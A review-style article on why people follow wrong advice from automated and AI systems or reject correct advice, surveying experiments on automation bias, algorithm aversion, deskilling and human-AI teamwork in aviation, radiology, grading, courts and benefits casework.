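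The extra work therefore seems to have made people less willing to override the system, but no worse at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones. Some may have found, while looking for the right figure, that the suggestion was correct. Beck and colleagues emphasise the additional missed errors, which matter most where missing an error is much worse than overriding a correct suggestion. If both mistakes are equally harmful and the system is usually right, overriding less often could improve accuracy. Many offices create a similar imbalance by requiring a written reason for an override but only a click for an approval.

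Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but this did not make them meaningfully more careful. The researchers suggest that the bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or that participants were already doing their best. Participants were also no more careful when the first three suggestions were all wrong than when they were all correct.

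### Deference to the machine

People may also follow wrong advice because they treat the computer as an authority. Aviation Today lists this among the explanations that Skitka and her colleagues considered, along with social loafing when people share a task with a computer.

Before a simulated flight, experimenters reminded professional pilots that there were five indicators of an engine fire besides the cockpit's alert system. During the flight, the system falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They may have failed to apply this rule because they deferred to the alert system, or because they were in too much of a hurry to check anything else.

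The evidence on shared responsibility is also ambiguous. In the simulator experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But they answered the question after the flights, so they may just have been describing what they had done.

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. She had 48 students fly alone and 96 fly in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students who flew alone. The co-pilots also had to solve arithmetic problems, so distraction could explain this result as easily as people making less effort because they had a partner.

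The same experiment varied the students' training. Telling them that they *must* verify every instruction did not significantly reduce their errors, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction. Students who learned about errors of omission and commission followed 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many events as the ordinarily trained students when the aid gave no instruction, and so no cue to check.

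Mammography is a stronger test of deference, because a radiologist can hardly assess a mammogram without looking at it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a category of BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a finding is. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

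| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare the radiologists' results with right and wrong advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done unaided. Still, the difference is very large for people who had the evidence in front of them, and Skitka's explanation, that people fail to check a second source, does not fit it well. Choosing a BI-RADS category takes judgement, unlike checking whether a gauge is in the red zone. A suggestion can shift that judgement towards the suggested category, which psychologists call anchoring, even if the radiologist does not regard the machine as an authority. She may also search the image less thoroughly once she has an answer to confirm.

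Attitudes towards AI also seem to play some part. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the wrong suggestions and were less accurate, even after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. Attitudes weren't randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics could explain their better results. The sceptics also rejected more of the correct suggestions. They were more accurate in a task where more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong, but might not be with a system that is right 95% of the time.

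### Why a more reliable system can lower the catch rate

Checking becomes less rewarding as a system improves. Suppose a careful check takes a caseworker five minutes and reveals half of the errors. If the system is wrong on 10% of files, she finds one error for every 20 files she checks, which takes 100 minutes. If it is wrong on 1%, she finds one for every 200, which takes nearly 17 hours. She then has good reason to check fewer files, although she will catch a smaller share of the errors. She is complacent only if she checks less than the remaining errors and their consequences warrant.

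Even people who look at every case miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered images, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything give up each search sooner and need stronger evidence before they report a find.

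In signal detection terms, they have raised their threshold for judging the machine wrong. That is partly sensible, as it was for the caseworker with the 99%-accurate system. But if a missed error would do serious harm, as with a weapon or a tumour, the threshold that feels natural after hundreds of cases without an error will be too high.

A lower catch rate does not necessarily mean that more errors get through. The share of all files that end in a missed error is:

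missed errors = (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)

where *a* is the system's accuracy. Suppose the caseworker catches 60% of the errors of a 90%-accurate system, so that 40 in every 1,000 files end in a missed error. If the office then gets a 99%-accurate system and her catch rate drops to 20%, only 8 do. The office is much better off, although her review contributes far less than it did. If the new system is only 92% accurate and her catch rate drops to 40%, 48 files in 1,000 end in a missed error, which is more than before. Small improvements in a system are therefore the ones most likely to backfire, because a modest fall in vigilance is enough to cancel them.

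### Following language models

A cockpit alert is a few words long, whereas a large language model can give a doctor a diagnosis with fluent reasons for it. Planted errors in such advice also mislead trained professionals. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed training in the use of AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group's recommendations contained no errors, while the other group's had errors planted in three of the six cases.

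The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The second group received wrong advice on only half of the cases, so if their scores on the other half were unaffected, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared. The trial had no group without AI advice, so part of the difference could be due to correct advice raising the first group's scores.

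Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did include such a comparison, though not with professionals at work. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition, called System 1, and slow deliberation, called System 2. Shaw and Nave add a System 3, reasoning done by an AI outside the brain. They predict that people will often adopt its output with minimal scrutiny, in place of their own intuition and deliberation, and call this "cognitive surrender".

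They tested the prediction in three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, using an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test. Each question on this test has a wrong answer that comes to mind at once. In a well-known example, five machines take five minutes to make five parts. How long would 100 machines take to make 100 parts? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five minutes. Participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

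In the first experiment, participants with the assistant were about 25 percentage points more accurate than those without it when its answers were right, and about 15 points less accurate when its answers were wrong. Using the assistant also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave added time pressure in the second experiment, and payment for correct answers with immediate feedback in the third. Both changes affected overall accuracy, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered it.

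The 15-point loss is good evidence of harm, because some participants gave up answers they would have got right alone. But cognitive surrender is broader than automation bias, since it also covers people who accept a *correct* answer without thinking about it, and they often do well. If the 25-point gain and the 15-point loss stayed the same size, consulting the assistant would improve accuracy as long as its share of correct answers, *a*, was above 37.5%, the point at which 25 × *a* equals 15 × (1 − *a*).

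The experiments also don't show that we need a third system of thinking to explain the results. People who save effort whenever an answer is available would behave much the same way, and Skitka's students did so with a far simpler machine. Wharton Executive Education (2026) summarises the theory as saying that System 3 influences today's decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do. Short reasoning puzzles can hardly establish that for decisions at work, where people know their subject, face the consequences and may see the same kind of case every day.

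### Loss of skill

The mechanisms described so far can lower a reviewer's catch rate within minutes. Over months or years, a reviewer who leaves the work to a machine may also lose the ability to recognise its mistakes. She would then catch fewer errors at any given rate of false overrides, however carefully she read the files.

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps, which doctors then used in some examinations but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the introduction with 648 from the three months after it, all done *without* AI. The adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least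 one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer), fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

The researchers think regular use of AI had made the doctors less able to find adenomas on their own. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the system arrived, from 795 to 1,382 when the examinations with AI are included. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer adenomas. Nobody randomly assigned patients to examinations with or without AI, so those examined without it may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

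Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got into the habit of waiting for the system to mark a polyp, and kept doing so when the system was switched off. Such a habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study measured neither directly. It also did not test whether the doctors had become more likely to accept the system's mistakes when it was on, so it is indirect evidence about how people review AI decisions. A randomised study that followed the same doctors for longer, and tested them on cases where the system was wrong, could settle much of this.

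Concern about skill long predates medical AI. Aviation Today argued in 2000 that a pilot who regularly switches off the computer and flies by hand is likely to monitor it better the rest of the time. This is plausible, but the article presents it as common sense and cites no experiment.

### What expertise protects against

Expertise helps most when a reviewer needs knowledge to recognise an error. In the emissions experiment, participants corrected 82% of suggestions with a mistyped or invented figure and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. A reviewer can catch a mistyped figure by comparing two numbers, but has to understand the rules to catch an invalid one. On one further table, the suggestion was correct but participants needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% judged it correctly.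 Beck and colleagues did not test experts, but a specialist in emissions accounting would presumably have done much better on these items.

The very experienced radiologists also did better when the advice was wrong, getting 45.5% of mammograms right, compared with 19.8% for inexperienced colleagues. All three groups were about equally accurate when the advice was right, so an office that looked only at those cases would not have noticed the difference. But wrong advice still badly misled the most experienced group. That group had only five radiologists, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

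Knowing about AI protects people from wrong advice less than knowing the subject does. The physicians in Pakistan had trained in using AI, but planted errors still lowered their scores. The students in Skitka's study were told that the aid could be wrong and the gauges could not, but they still followed the aid's wrong instructions about two thirds of the time.

Experience does not make people check, either. The pilots who shut down a working engine knew which indicators to check and had just been reminded of them. In a study of professional pilots, Mosier and colleagues found that the more experienced ones were more prone to errors of omission. Long experience with automation that nearly always works may teach people to stop checking it. If so, a reviewer could become better at judging files over the years but less likely to open them.

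## Why do people reject good advice from a machine?

A caseworker who does open the file can still make the opposite mistake and overrule a correct recommendation. Psychologists have studied this mostly with forecasts, where a simple formula often does better than an expert. People frequently prefer the expert's judgement or their own anyway. This is sometimes a mistake, but sometimes they have relevant information that the formula doesn't include.

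### After people see an algorithm err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on this preference. In the first, 361 people acted as university admissions officers. They received eight facts about each of a series of real MBA students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well the student had done compared with classmates. A statistical model also predicted each student's performance from the same facts.

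The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group made 15 forecasts and learned after each one how the student had done. Another group saw the model's 15 forecasts and the actual results. A third group made their own forecasts and also saw the model's, and the last group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result. The choice applied to all ten students, and nobody could adjust the model's forecasts.

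The model was the better choice in all five experiments, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to choose it, including those who had seen them alongside their own. Seeing their own mistakes did not make people significantly less likely to choose their own forecasts.

| Study | Participants | Task | Average bonus using the model | Average bonus using the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
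| 1 | 361 | MBA students | $1.78 | $1.38 |
| 2 | 206 | MBA students | $1.77 | $1.09 |
| 3a | 410 | Airline passengers | $0.48 | $0.31 |
| 3b | 1,036 | Airline passengers | $0.49 | $0.30 |
| 4 | 354 | MBA students | $1.79 | $1.38 |

(The maximum bonus was $10 in the MBA studies and $1 in the others.)

In studies 3a and 3b, participants ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In study 4, the human forecasts came from another participant. Participants who bet on human forecasts could expect to lose about a fifth of their bonus in study 1 and about two fifths in study 3b.

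Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these participants were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in study 3a this difference could have been due to chance. Similar earlier experiments had given weaker results, so the researchers repeated study 3a with many more people as study 3b, and the effect held.

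Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were also less confident in it. In study 1, their average confidence in the model was about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with about 3.1 among those who had not seen its forecasts. Confidence in their own forecasts was near 2.6 in both groups. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were about equally confident in the model and in themselves, but most still bet on their own forecasts.

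Unrealistic expectations may explain part of the drop. In study 3b, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. In fact, the model got 6 and people got 2. Anyone who expects 30 and sees the model get 6 has good reason to think less of it, but choosing a less accurate human forecaster instead is still a mistake.

Seeing the model perform did not always make people much less likely to bet on it. Among study 3b participants who thought the model would make perfect predictions more often than they would, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

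### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. The advice, one pound below the true weight, was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm.

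They measured the weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully adopted).

| Task | Weight when the source was "an algorithm" | Weight when the source was "people" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predicting how much one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Participants gave the algorithm more weight in all three tasks. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the outcome of the last experiment, and the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

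People can prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's and still use it too little. Participants who preferred the algorithm should have moved their guesses more than halfway towards its advice, because an average of hundreds of guesses is normally much better than one person's guess.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) used the same kind of design with professionals. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already marked correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. The others saw only one, so the fair grade was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggestion to a colleague or to an AI system, and each teacher then gave her own grade.

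The suggested grades were three points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if it was labeled as a colleague's and 1.58 if it was labeled as an AI's. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the average errors were 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results for lenient suggestions don't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh suggestions, in either direction.

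Teachers corrected the AI's harsh grades less than the colleague's, which is closer to automation bias than to a general aversion to algorithms. But every suggested grade was wrong, so the experiment can't show how readily teachers would reject a correct grade from an AI.

The teachers rated the AI grader well below the colleague and were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade, so a high opinion of AI does not explain why they deferred to it. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the result for harsh grades to teachers seeing the AI as more competent, but in their own data teachers rated it as less able than the colleague for harsh grades too. The teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may have been justifying what they had just done.

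### What reconciles the results

Some participants in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues saw the algorithm make mistakes, but participants in the advice experiments never saw its results. Forecasting participants who had not seen the algorithm perform also chose it more often than they chose the human, so the two papers' findings agree for people who know nothing of an algorithm's record. Logg and colleagues complain that later work cites the earlier paper as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, which it never claimed.

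The experiments also differ in what people compared the algorithm with. In the advice experiments, the alternative was the judgment of a stranger or a group of strangers, while in most of the forecasting experiments it was the participant's own. Logg and colleagues tested the effect of this difference using the airline task without any feedback. Some participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and another person's, and others chose between the algorithm's and their own. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate.

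Expertise can also lead people to discount an algorithm's advice. In a further experiment, national security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave it less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

A benefits office resembles the forecasting experiments in that a caseworker has professional experience, compares the system with her own judgement, and learns about its mistakes when families appeal. Unlike the participants, she can usually reject or adjust one recommendation without giving up the system.

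Other research also suggests that aversion is not a fixed attitude. Logg and colleagues mention a 1999 experiment in which people still preferred a computer's arguments on logic problems after seeing it err. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) note that over a billion people use Google Maps, yet people resist algorithms for medical decisions and tasks that seem subjective.

In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) found that people preferred a human medical provider to an AI only when the two had performed equally well in the past. When people knew that the AI had done better, they clearly preferred the AI. These findings came from re-examining the data in a 2019 paper by Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, which had claimed that people always prefer the human. Choosing a human who is just as good doesn't reduce accuracy, so it isn't algorithm aversion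 under the stricter definition.

Evidence from businesses is harder to interpret. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020) cites a 2003 survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that used them made fewer forecasting errors, but better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt algorithms.

### Too much weight on one's own judgement

People underuse advice from other people too. In ordinary advice experiments, according to Logg and colleagues, they move their own estimate only 30–35% of the way towards another person's, when averaging the two would generally be more accurate. Someone with this habit will reject good advice from a machine even if they have no bias against machines.

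People also become more confident in their own judgement when a task feels easier. In study 2 by Dietvorst and colleagues, some participants earned money for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth. They were as confident in the model as participants under stricter rules, but they were more confident in themselves and chose the model less often. The looser rule made success easier for both the participants and the model, and the model still forecast better.

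*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured how much weight experts give to an AI's predictions. The researchers asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of abnormalities in chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest specialists.

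The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's but did not become more accurate on average.

To explain this, the researchers used a version of Bayes' rule, which gives the correct way to combine two pieces of evidence. It works with odds rather than probabilities:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds)

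The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the patient had the condition than if the patient did not. An ideal reasoner gives the AI's evidence and her own a weight of 1 each, as long as she counts only what the AI's evidence adds to her own. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI's evidence and 0.88 for their own.

Suppose a radiologist thinks a condition is 50% likely, and the AI's prediction is nine times as likely if the patient has it as if the patient doesn't. If this evidence is entirely new to her, she should raise her estimate to 90%. If she gives the evidence a weight of 0.26, she raises her estimate only to about 64%.

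The radiologists made a second error. They and the AI look at the same X-ray, so part of the AI's evidence repeats what they have already seen. The model of their decisions that best fitted the data was one in which they ignored this overlap. For example, when the AI put the probability of a condition between 20% and 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

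This overlap makes 0.26 harder to interpret, because a radiologist should discount evidence she has already counted. In two other versions of the model, which removed the overlap first, the weights were 0.25 and 0.53. Radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight in every version, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a person who weights her own evidence correctly but gives the AI too little weight can't be worse off for seeing its predictions, though she can be if she ignores the overlap between her evidence and the AI's. This fits their results, in which AI assistance improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain.

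They call the low weight "automation neglect", and it does not necessarily involve distrust. About 60% of the radiologists had used AI tools before, and only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so the radiologists might have given a colleague's opinion just as little weight.

The result is consistent with the mammography experiment, in which wrong advice badly misled radiologists. A person who adjusts their judgment partway towards every prediction will benefit too little from the correct ones and still be somewhat misled by the wrong ones.

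### Special cases and blame

People may also believe that a formula can't do justice to an individual. Participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues thought humans were better than the model at treating each MBA student individually and at detecting exceptions. They saw no such advantage for US states. But the model was more accurate for students too, so any benefit from individual attention did not outweigh participants' other errors. These ratings were exploratory and don't show that the belief caused anyone to reject the model.

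Some Greek teachers had similar concerns. Among comments with reservations about AI grading, three in four were about its inability to consider a pupil's circumstances, such as illness or family problems, and one in four were about technical limits.

Fear of blame is another plausible reason to reject a machine's advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. Dietvorst and Bartels cite the same research as showing that people prefer doctors who do not consult algorithms. A doctor who knows this has a reason to avoid them, but these studies examined onlookers' judgments rather than doctors' decisions.

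The radiology experiment tested one version of this idea more directly, namely that radiologists who fear being sued for a missed disease might raise their estimates when the AI gives a high probability of disease but refuse to lower them when it gives a low one. On average, radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and a model of such one-sided caution fitted the data worse.

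Fear of blame can also lead people to follow the machine's advice. A caseworker who wrongly overrides a recommendation has to explain why she ignored the system, but if she follows a bad one, she can point to the system. Whether fear of blame leads people to accept or reject advice probably depends on whom the office holds responsible for mistakes.

### False alarms

A detector's false alarms are much more visible than its successes. The fraud detector described earlier classifies 99% of files correctly, but nearly all of those are files it doesn't flag, so nobody notices that it was right. The caseworker sees the alarms, and about ten in eleven of those are false.

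She may be right or wrong to dismiss the alarms, depending on what a check and a missed fraud cost. If she checks every alarm, she finds about one fraud in every 11 checks, so checking is worthwhile if a missed fraud costs more than about 11 times as much as a check. If a check costs £30 and a missed fraud £5,000, she spends about £330 to save £5,000, and ignoring the alarms would be a serious mistake. If the detector were instead looking for minor errors that cost £100 to fix later, she would be right to ignore the alarms.

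Experience can mislead her about which situation she is in. There is about a 39% chance that her first ten alarms are all false, and about a 15% chance that her first 20 are. If she concludes after ten false alarms that the detector is useless, she will stop checking its alarms. She will then never find out which later ones were real, so nothing can correct her low opinion of the detector.

For this reason, a less sensitive detector might catch more fraud. If it flagged 90% of fraudulent applications instead of 99%, but only 0.1% of honest ones instead of 1%, nearly half of its alarms would be real. Staff who checked all of them would catch 90% of the fraud. With the original detector, staff who had come to check only half of the alarms, chosen at random, would catch about 50%.

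### When rejecting the advice is right

Reviewers may reject a system's advice because they have information it lacks, so the word "aversion", which implies a mistake, may not fit. In the radiology experiment, the AI received only the X-ray. A cloudy patch in the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough. Giving radiologists the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, while giving them the AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it.

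The radiologists' own assessments also contained useful information that the AI's predictions lacked. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that an ideal combination of the two would rank a randomly chosen patient with a condition above one without it 88% of the time, compared with 85% for the AI alone. Radiologists were therefore right not to adopt the AI's predictions wholesale, even though the AI was more accurate than most of them.

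Extra information justifies overriding the system only if it bears on the answer. If a caseworker learns by phone that an applicant has moved out, she has a decisive fact that the system lacks. The system also lacks her impression of the applicant's handwriting, but that impression is probably irrelevant to eligibility.

A reviewer may also reject advice because the system ignores how harmful each kind of error is. If missing a disease is four times as bad as ordering an unnecessary follow-up, a doctor should order one whenever the disease is more than 20% likely. If the AI labels every patient below 50% as "clear", she will overrule it on every patient between 20% and 50%, even if she fully accepts its probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues could distinguish such cases from misjudged evidence because they asked radiologists separately for a probability and a treatment decision.

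Similarly, one Greek teacher asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back. A teacher who raised that child's grade might still agree with an AI about every answer in the exercise. An accuracy score can't show whether a grade *should* take such consequences into account, because that depends on what grading is for.

The experiments differ in how well they separate justified rejection from bias. Dietvorst and colleagues gave participants the same facts as the model and paid them only for accuracy, which rules out both justifications. Participants who saw the model outperform them and still bet on themselves made a mistake by the experiment's own standard. Experiments that change only the label on the advice show whether people treat a machine differently from a person, but not how much weight the advice of either deserves. Researchers can measure the right weight only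 with a benchmark that combines the reviewer's own assessment with the AI's prediction, as in the radiology experiment.

An office could apply the same test to a sample of files. For each file, it would need the caseworker's own assessment before she saw the recommendation, the reasons for her decision, the downsides she weighed, and a reliable answer. Checking only appealed files would reveal little about wrongful payments, since few families appeal a decision to pay them.

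## Do reviewers with calibrated trust perform better in practice?

On average, people working with an AI system do better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. That average mixes people who trusted the system appropriately with people who did not, so it can't show whether calibrated trust helps. In newer experiments that come closer to answering this, people accept fewer wrong recommendations and reject fewer correct ones when they are told which recommendations are reliable. There is much less evidence that reviewers can work this out for themselves.

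### The average result

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people and the AI did separately and together. Because the tasks were scored differently, the researchers converted every difference to Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

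| Person and AI together, compared with | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
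| The better of the two, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

A decision task has a fixed set of options, as when a caseworker grants or refuses an application, while a creation task, such as writing a text, is open-ended. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of the experiments resemble a review office in this respect. But results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to how any one office will do. Where the law requires a human decision, the comparison with people alone may also matter more than the comparison with whichever does better alone, the person or the AI.

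Combinations of people and AI gained most where people were better than the AI on their own. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with earlier experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate in each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. People classifying photographs of birds were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone.

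Participants could have achieved the hotel result without judging when to trust the AI. Someone who took the AI's answer on a random 78% of the reviews, and used her own on the rest, would also expect to get 69% right. Random choice can't explain the bird result, because it would produce an accuracy between 73% and 81%. Participants must either have had some idea of which answers to take from the AI, or have looked at the photographs again because of its answers. But this compares two tasks, not two kinds of reviewer, and an AI's mistakes may be easier to see in bird photographs than in hotel reviews.

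The shortfall also appears with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (*AutoAnalysis*, October 2026) reported an update that covers only generative AI and draws on 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments never measured the AI alone. An office that also left out this measurement would see the improvement but miss the shortfall.

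AI agents searched for the papers in *AutoAnalysis* and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. *AutoAnalysis* also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this finding was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

### Three experiments from 2026

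A court study gives an example of a successful combination. When a defendant doesn't respond to a lawsuit, a court can issue a default judgment for the plaintiff, but it should first check that the plaintiff's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that checks debt collection cases against seven such requirements and quotes the passages behind each recommendation. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant.

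Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time. They also made fewer errors of both kinds in two of the three defect categories.

| Type of defect | Defective cases caught, without → with AI | Sound cases passed, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Should block the judgment | 73% → 82% | 82% → 91% |
| Should reduce the amount | 61% → 94% | 93% → 91% |
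| Requires an amended complaint | 86% → 89% | 69% → 82% |

The improvement from 73% to 82% is a difference of one case, because only 11 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a defect that should have blocked the judgment. The fall in wrongly rejected cases is based on far more reviews. These percentages measure students' final decisions, not their responses to the AI, so they aren't catch rates or false-override rates. Worledge and colleagues report that students with the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted a few that students without it had avoided.

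Students with the assistant were also one to three points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and about two points less accurate on the seventh. The study did not establish that their advantage over the assistant was more than chance. The students also worked under easier conditions than court staff. They had up to ten minutes per case, while staff spend about four, and could presumably check more of the quoted passages.

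Expert quiz players did even better with AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments where 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. On one type of question, a team gave its own answer, saw two AI answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and a randomly picked AI answer would have been right 59.4% of the time. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% they would have reached by picking the right AI answer whenever there was one.

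The teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where they needed one, and they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where their own answer was right. The 1.7% is low partly because it includes many questions on which the AI systems were right and so could not have misled anyone. When both systems gave the same wrong answer, teams gave up a right answer more than 10% of the time. When one system repeated a team's own wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the right one 64.5% of the time.

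The tournament also favoured cooperation, because the question writers had set out to exploit differences between what people and AI systems find hard. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found far less to gain from cooperation on a broader set of 1,886 questions, which included reading long documents and detecting deception. The study compared GPT-5-mini, a language model from OpenAI, with members of the public. On the questions used to test combinations of the two, the model was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of participants was right 49.9% of the time.

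The researchers then tried several rules for choosing between the two answers based on how confident each side was. The best rule reached 69.3%, an improvement of 0.4 points that could easily be due to chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect rule could have added only about nine points. The rules identified hardly any of these questions because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

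Xu and colleagues also showed participants the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. Participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence of overreliance, but wrong advice didn't lower accuracy overall. The result mainly shows that the suggestions did little to help people correct the model, which is a reviewer's job.

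### Confidence scores that match the answers

None of these experiments changed how well people's trust matched the AI's reliability while keeping the AI's answers the same. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, AAAI) came close. The researchers gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered each puzzle, saw a supposed AI system's answer labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and then answered again. The researchers had scripted the system to be right on ten of the puzzles.

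The system's confidence label was well calibrated on eight puzzles, where it was high for right answers and low for wrong ones. It was miscalibrated on seven, where the reverse was true. The other five had a medium label. Participants were not told which labels to believe. Their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points between their first and final answers when the label was well calibrated, and by 2 points when it was miscalibrated.

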